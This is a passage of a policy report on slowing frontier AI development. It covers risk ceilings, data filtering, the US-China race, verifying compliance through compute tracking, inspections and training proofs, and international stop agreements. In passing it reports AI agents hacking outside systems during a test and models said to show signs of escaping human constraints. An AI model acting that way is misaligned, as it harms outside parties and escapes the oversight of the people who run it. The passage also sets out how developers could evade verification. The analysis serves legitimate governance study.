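Lifland and colleagues would ideally finish with a ceiling on risk, judged by independent assessors. Companies would have a reason to agree on safer methods, even ones ten times less efficient, because these would lower everybody's measured risk. Their example limit of 1% a month for each company would still allow one company to create a risk of about 11% over a year. Five companies at the limit would create a combined risk of about 45% over the same period, if their risks were independent. A ceiling for the whole industry would be safer, but companies would compete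 for shares of it. Lifland and colleagues warn that judging risk is subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could do more damage with this rule than with the simpler ones.

IFP, a think tank, proposes a more conditional plan. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as building applications and serving customers. A company that doubted the danger would lose nothing by accepting the plan unless a threshold was crossed.

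Lifland and colleagues think the US government could already order companies to slow down, with little preparation. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog disagrees. No existing statute mentions frontier training runs or limits on capability, so the government would probably have to rely on emergency economic powers or the Defense Production Act. The Supreme Court recently refused, by six votes to three, to read those emergency powers as allowing peacetime tariffs. If the comment is right, an order to pace AI would immediately be challenged in court, and companies would have to decide whether to hold back while they waited for a ruling.

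### Competition as progress and as a check on power

Opponents of limits dispute that competition is mainly a problem. They argue that it makes companies improve their products and gives customers a choice, and that no single company can dictate how people use AI as long as others offer something as good. Although OpenAI now wants shared limits, it also writes in its November statement that competition drives progress and "helps prevent a concentration of power".

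A limit could weaken that check. Khan describes the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's June plan as a tollbooth that a start-up would reach just as it tried to join the frontier. The effect would depend on where the threshold was set and who paid. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States, so keeping out even one company would be a real loss of competition. The government could reduce the problem by paying for evaluations, but a firm cap on capability would still stop a newcomer from overtaking the leaders.

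Competition can also reward safety. At the signing of the accord, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "safety is how trust is earned". A hospital that worries about leaks or errors will pay more for a careful supplier. This works when customers can see the danger and would be harmed by it themselves. Hugging Face was not buying anything from OpenAI when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test, and no customer could have judged beforehand how well OpenAI had secured that test. Basu notes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This suggests that the market had not made them careful enough, though it does not prove that competition was the reason.

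Liability is the remedy that best fits the opponents' view, because it lets companies choose their own pace and makes them pay for what goes wrong. In the first version of the example, an expected liability cost of more than one unit would make holding back the better choice. However, a company cannot pay more than everything it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent catastrophes that would cost more than that.

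### What content rules cost a company

Supporters of content rules can argue that they largely avoid this contest. A developer that leaves dangerous material out of its training content doesn't have to slow down, and filtering is cheap. If training Tern cost $300 million and filtering made up under 1% of that, as in O'Brien and colleagues' work, filtering would cost less than $3 million, and no rival would gain much of a lead by skipping it.

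The larger cost is the lost revenue from customers who need the missing knowledge. Suppose Tern earns $10 billion a year, and half a per cent of that comes from vaccine laboratories and other users who need the excluded virology. Tern could lose up to $50 million a year, far more than the filter cost, though it could win some of this back by giving approved scientists a separate version. If narrower exclusions turned out not to last and Tern had to remove all of medicine, a tenth of its revenue might be at risk, and a rival that kept the material would have a much better product to sell to hospitals.

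Filtering a short list of pathogen topics out of training data therefore seems easy to sustain under competition. Developers would gain little by cheating, so a modest fine or the embarrassment of exposure could outweigh the benefit, and many already filter their data voluntarily. Their reluctance to publish the details makes it hard for rivals to know how thorough they are, but this matters little while the gain from cheating is so small.

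Making Tern a poor hacker would probably make it a poor programmer too. A company that did this alone would lose customers to rivals that didn't, just as it would if it alone limited its model's capability.

Even when companies follow a rule on training content, it does not reduce their competition in other areas. Two companies that both exclude every dangerous protocol from their training data can still compete to be the first to automate their own research, and each can gain a few weeks by cutting short the tests on its newest model.

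## Rivalry between the United States and China, and whether compliance can be checked

An American law could bind every American company at once, but not DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or any other Chinese developer. This was President Trump's main reason for rejecting a slowdown. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay came out, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. He also expected winning to help deal with the risks, as Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted "some guardrails" but said that losing the American edge would threaten national security.

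Amodei agrees that the lead matters. His essay warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. But he and Trump disagree about whether the United States can slow down without losing its lead.

### How long the American lead is

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. In July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary score for Kimi K3 on Epoch's index that matched those of American models released 4.4 to 5.3 months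 earlier.

Other figures make the gap look much smaller. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. These are differences in test scores, and they don't show how long it would take to catch up. A 2.7% gap equals more than six months of progress if the best score rises by 5% a year, but only about one month if it rises by 30% a year.

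The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. scaling01 found Kimi K3 only about six weeks behind American models on an index that gives 58% of its weight to agents and short programming tasks. All these estimates cover only released models, and American companies have been holding back stronger ones, so the real gap is probably larger.

Suppose the lead is seven months and the United States slows down for a year. What remains of the lead depends on whether Chinese developers can keep up their speed without a fast American frontier to follow:

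| American policy for one year | Chinese progress is independent | Half of Chinese speed comes from following the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Half the usual speed | United States leads by 1 month | United States leads by 4 months |
| Complete halt | China leads by 5 months | United States leads by 1 month |

A modest speed limit would use up less of the lead. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would cause a 126-day delay, which would use up about four months of the United States' seven-month lead even if China did not slow down. A halt of a year or more is much riskier if Chinese progress is independent, so the risk depends heavily on which column of the table is closer to the truth.

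### How much Chinese developers rely on American models

Lifland and colleagues respond to Trump's argument by saying that if American companies developed frontier models more slowly, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models by training on their answers.

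In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Moonshot had more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude and MiniMax had more than 13 million, while DeepSeek had so few that they would make a negligible difference to its next model.

Even the larger numbers may matter less than they seem. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes from experience at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils. He says distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point for later training, and the big gains come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Chinese companies distil because it is much cheaper than paying experts to write examples, but China has plenty of experts. If Beren is right, an American slowdown would raise Chinese companies'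 costs more than it would slow their progress.

The White House said in a memorandum of 23 April that distilled models match the originals only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. Chinese developers must be adding something of their own if their models sometimes do better than the ones they copied.

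Chinese developers do this with far fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet scaling01 found that Chinese scores had risen faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025. The comparison used the two fastest-growing Chinese laboratories, which exaggerates the trend. Chinese developers may be gaining through distillation, or because catching up is easier than leading once the leader has shown which methods work. Either way, they would lose some of this speed if the United States slowed down.

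mtslive, in *America First*, notices that some of the people who fear China would overtake a slower United States also think Chinese progress depends on American models. Both can be partly true, but the more China depends on American models, the less the United States has to fear from slowing down. Nobody has measured the dependence well enough to say whether the half assumed in the table is too high or too low.

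### Chinese positions

Chinese officials have objected more to how Americans describe the slowdown than to the idea of slowing down. In September Beijing called the American appeals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reports. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Amodei had just called a Chinese lead a grave danger, and a spokesperson would presumably have objected to that whatever the government thought of a slowdown. Open Magazine describes China as promoting cooperation while refusing to treat AI governance as a contest that others must stop China from winning.

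Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai are also suspicious of the complaints about distillation. They argue that the United States has used the issue to unite Congress, the executive branch and the companies behind a common agenda.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls China's domestic AI rules the most extensive and detailed in the world. They include mandatory registration and testing of models, and Carnegie finds that they did not dramatically slow innovation. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. The same month, an essay from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who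 studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

An essay in a Party journal is not a negotiating offer, and a government that takes an intelligence explosion seriously might decide to race. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution gave some evidence against this in April, when he told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to strengthen the whole economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. If so, they would give up less by accepting a mutual limit at the frontier than Americans tend to assume. But Chinese companies may have different goals from the government's, and DeepSeek's founder has said that his company is pursuing general intelligence.

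The Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, urged the American and Chinese governments to use President Xi's planned White House visit later in September to gain time for work on controlling AI. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, hoped that Chinese developers looking at the same problems would reach the same conclusion. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident.

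### Amodei and Huang on chips and open models

Amodei wants to protect the American lead by keeping advanced chips out of China. In January 2026 he compared selling them there to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. His position fits his call for pacing, because a longer lead lets American companies spend more time on safety without falling behind.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that export controls push Chinese companies to make their own chips, and that the United States gains more if developers everywhere build on American technology. Parekh notes that Huang and Amodei have disagreed all year about China and open-source AI. Huang briefed two House committees privately at the start of December and was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

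The best test so far is the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that Trump agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that the sales help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of compute in the short term, but do not seem to have changed China's push for home-made chips. This weakens Huang's argument that sales would keep China dependent on American chips. It only partly supports Amodei's argument, because it suggests that China will build its own chip industry with or without controls. In that case, controls would extend the American lead for some years but not permanently.

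Huang has praised Chinese open models, and Nvidia publishes its own. More people running models means more demand for chips. Amodei has called openness a red herring, arguing that a large model is expensive to run whether or not its developer publishes it. This may be true of an ordinary customer's costs, but it does not address the safety concern that nobody can recall a model once it is published.

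Both men have money at stake, because controls would reduce Nvidia's chip sales and weaken Anthropic's competition. They disagree less about domestic rules. Parekh points out that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, which would have directly reduced chip sales.

### Counting chips

A limit on both countries would remove much of the argument that slowing down means losing the lead, but neither government would take the other's word that it was complying. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that states may be unable to agree at all unless they can check compliance. Inspectors would have to confirm that known data centres were being used as declared and that there were no secret ones.

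Large training runs are hard to hide because somebody has to make the chips, put up the building and connect the power. Training Tern, for example, takes 6 × 10^25 operations. An H100, a common Nvidia chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. To finish in 90 days, Tern's makers would need about 19,000 H100s, which would draw around 27 megawatts, more than 20,000 American homes use.

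The chips are also easy to trace at their source, since Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors could compare manufacturers' sales records with the chips that each country declares, then use satellite images and electricity data to look for any that are missing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that physical inspections could begin immediately, given access to the data centres. A security feature inside each chip could instead report its location remotely, but this would take longer to develop.

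Checking compliance gets harder as China makes more of its own chips, because inspectors would then depend on records from Chinese factories. A chip count also shows only how much computing is possible, so inspectors would still have to find out whether the owners use the chips to train models or to serve customers.

### Putting inspectors inside the laboratories

A perplexity score leaves no physical trace. A company runs the test on its own computers and reports the score, so it could test an older model or a copy it had deliberately made worse. The UN brief says that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. An outside evaluator would need to run the test and also confirm that the company had no better model elsewhere.

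That requires people inside the company. Amodei's embedded evaluators would do this job within one country. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China send inspectors into each other's laboratories, an arrangement it calls whole-lab inspection. The inspectors could read internal messages, code, work logs and records of what every chip was doing, but not change anything. They could also walk around the data centres and question staff. Because no human could read everything, AI agents would search the records and flag possible violations.

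Inspectors with this access could check compliance with quite detailed rules. They could see which jobs used the most compute and whether those jobs were capability research, how long AI agents worked without supervision, and what skills the post-training tasks were meant to teach. These checks need no new technology, and they have a precedent in arms control, where American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads by hand for more than two decades.

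One objection to inspections is that a Chinese inspector in San Francisco would learn a great deal about how to build frontier models. AI Frontiers replies that laboratories already leak through staff who change jobs, spies and hackers, so a rival government would gain little. But leaks are partial and take effort, whereas an inspector with access to all the code could learn every improvement as soon as it was made. The leader would be giving up much of its lead, and a president whose main aim is to keep that lead would be hard to persuade. The exchange is more attractive to a government that has already decided to stop advancing, because its secrets are less useful to a rival that has stopped too.

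### Proving what a model was trained on

Training content is much easier to hide than chips. The 20 trillion tokens of Tern's training text would take up about 80 terabytes, which fits on a handful of hard drives. The 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used to restore hazardous knowledge would fit on a memory stick, so an inspector who searched a building and didn't find them could not conclude that they weren't there.

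In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud suggested a different approach, in which the developer proves how it made the model:

1. During training, the developer records digital fingerprints of its data, code and random settings, so that it cannot change its account later.
2. It saves copies of the model at regular intervals.
3. An inspector picks some of these intervals, starts from the saved copy, repeats the training on the declared data and checks that the result matches the next copy.
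4. The inspector also checks whether each copy predicts the latest training data unusually well. Models briefly overfit to what they have just seen, so a copy that shows no such effect probably learned from something else.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud found that their checks caught many kinds of cheating, but a small amount of hidden data is hard to catch with any check that works by sampling. Suppose Tern's makers save 1,000 copies and an inspector repeats 20 of the intervals between them, using 2% of the original computation. The inspector has about an 88% chance of catching the makers if they used forbidden data in 100 intervals, but only a 2% chance if they used it in one. A single interval covers 20 billion tokens, far more than the 300 million they would need.

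The proof also doesn't cover what happens after the inspection. Tern's makers could pass and then retrain a copy on the forbidden material. By the usual rule of thumb, training on 300 million tokens would take about 9 × 10^20 operations, or roughly one part in 67,000 of the compute used for the original training. An inspector would therefore also have to confirm that the model customers use is the one that passed.

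Engineers are only beginning to test such systems on real hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists "agreed training code and data" among the claims that developers might one day prove. Amodo, a hardware company that works on these tools and so has an interest in their success, is building a pilot that repeats computations on a single rack of H200 chips, far less hardware than a frontier training run uses. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. For now, inspectors could check compute fairly well and, with access to the laboratory, could check scores, but they could not reliably check that a developer had left something out of its training content.

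### An agreement to stop

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete draft of an international limit. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the advance of general AI, possibly for decades, while people continue to use existing models.

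The draft sets limits on both training and hardware:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Anyone who trains a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs approval and must accept monitoring.
- Nobody may keep chips worth more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Tern would exceed the ceiling by a factor of 60, and many models well behind the frontier would also exceed it. Sixteen H100s running continuously would take about 300 years to train Tern and five years to reach the ceiling. But they would reach the lower threshold in about 18 days, so a small unmonitored site could break the approval rule unnoticed.

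Better methods would slowly undo any fixed limit on compute, including this ceiling, so the draft also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. This is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

Under the draft agreement, intelligence agencies and inspectors would look for secret projects. If a country openly defied the agreement, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, cut off its chip supply, and if necessary disrupt the project by other means. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan leaves existing chips intact, so a country that withdrew could start training soon afterwards. Destroying the chips and the factories would give everyone else perhaps a decade to respond, but it would also end most present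 uses of AI.

They concede that there is no political will for such an agreement yet and that an authoritarian government could abuse some of its tools. They think the present course is worse, since it could leave control of superintelligence with perhaps one to ten people. That is a reasonable comparison if superintelligence is coming soon. For someone who doubts it, monitoring researchers for decades would be very hard to justify.

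### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project also wants an agreement between the United States and China, but does not want AI development to stop for decades. Its *AI 2040* describes a detailed scenario called "Plan A", in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan in which each country declares its computing sites and the world temporarily stops training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. Each country can then see what the others are doing and ask for a ban on anything it dislikes. Companies do not publish their models' weights, partly because a secret project could use them to start an intelligence explosion.

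The authors considered a longer, more complete stop, which they call Plan S and which is similar to the one Scher and colleagues want. They expect even a well-run version to collapse within a decade or so, since arms-control treaties do not last forever. The race would then resume, possibly in worse conditions. They would rather use the years of cooperation to develop AI carefully. The choice between these approaches depends on how long a deal would hold, and there is little evidence about that.

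Plan A proposes to deal with open cheating through "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". Each country would build its new data centres where the other could easily seize them, so neither could leave the agreement with its computing power intact. In the scenario, China's are in Canada and America's are in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, American forces would move on the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its own chips before the Americans could capture them.

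The arrangement is ingenious, but it requires both governments to place some of their most valuable property within reach of a rival. Plan A also allows the number of data centres to grow. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, accepts that this would speed up a later race if the deal failed and the chips survived.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes the more basic criticism that monitoring can show that a country has broken a rule, but gives no country a reason to stay in the agreement once its leaders or its relative power change. Friedman adds that the plan needs declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI compute and that, by its own account, many of the necessary verification systems do not exist. If the world had 20 million chips as powerful as an H100, the missing 1% would be 200,000 chips. A single government that controlled all of them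 could train ten models like Tern in 90 days.

Other critics said that tracking so many chips would create a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that people in the technology industry tend to describe ordinary regulation as world dictatorship. That reply seems right for chips in large data centres, which few people own, but it is less convincing for the research bans in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would require monitoring people.

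Commenters on the *AI 2040* announcement raised a problem that neither design solves. One wanted to bar researchers from sharing new methods, because someone might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Another replied that American and Chinese inspectors in each other's laboratories would still learn of such an algorithm, and that each government could then run it in secret.

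### Threatening sabotage

If no agreement is possible, governments might restrain each other by threat. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. The expectation of sabotage would deter each government from trying.

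To make this less likely to cause a war, they recommended that governments explain beforehand how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. They also wanted chips to be tracked better to keep them from terrorists.

Critics doubt that the threat would work as nuclear deterrence does. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack, whereas this threat requires a government to strike first, based on its own judgement that a rival's project has become too dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that rivals could not observe progress towards superintelligence reliably enough to make that judgement, and might miss a breakthrough in algorithms or attack a harmless project by mistake. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND also questioned the comparison with nuclear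 deterrence.

The difficulty of measuring capability strengthens Arnold's point. Companies that can inspect their own models disagree about how fast capability is rising, and a foreign intelligence agency would know much less. Whole-lab inspection would help by letting a government read a rival's logs instead of guessing. Hendrycks also suggested the idea behind whole-lab inspection, and the AI Frontiers proposal keeps sabotage only as a fallback if one side refuses inspectors or expels them.

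### One open-weight model without the rule

A country gives up very little by adopting a rule on training content, so such a rule seems to need no treaty. Whether it works without one depends on the danger it is meant to prevent.

If every American developer left dangerous virology out of its training content, but one developer elsewhere kept it in and published the weights, a terrorist could download that model. Protection against misuse is therefore only as good as the weakest safeguards on any capable model the public can get. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, so an American exclusion might keep a given level of help from attackers for about that long.

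Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how Chinese open-weight models are already spreading around the world because people can run and adapt them freely. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without refusing when British and American government institutes tested it, though it was well behind the best American models at this. The tests did not cover biology, but they show that a developer may publish a model close to the frontier without effective safeguards.

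An attacker could also paste a protocol from the open model into a stronger American one, which could work with it despite the filtering.

By contrast, a country could adopt rules on content that shapes a model's own behaviour alone without losing anything. If examples of honest conduct make Tern less likely to break out of a test, its makers and their neighbours benefit whatever Chinese companies do.

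A limit on capability has the same weakness as a rule against misuse, since one open model above the limit makes it pointless for everybody. But a capability limit is easier to check than a content rule, because training such a model from scratch takes a large data centre that satellites can see. A developer could break a content rule with a memory stick and so little computing that the draft by Scher and colleagues would not require monitoring.

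Open-weight models are easier to inspect because anyone can download them and test what information they can provide, without proof of what the training content was. The test would have to happen before publication, and each country could test its own developers' models. China could add questions about pathogens to the tests it already requires without admitting foreign inspectors, and its government has as much reason as any other to fear an engineered virus. This would require far less trust than a shared limit on capability, but it would have to include every country with a developer able to train such a model.
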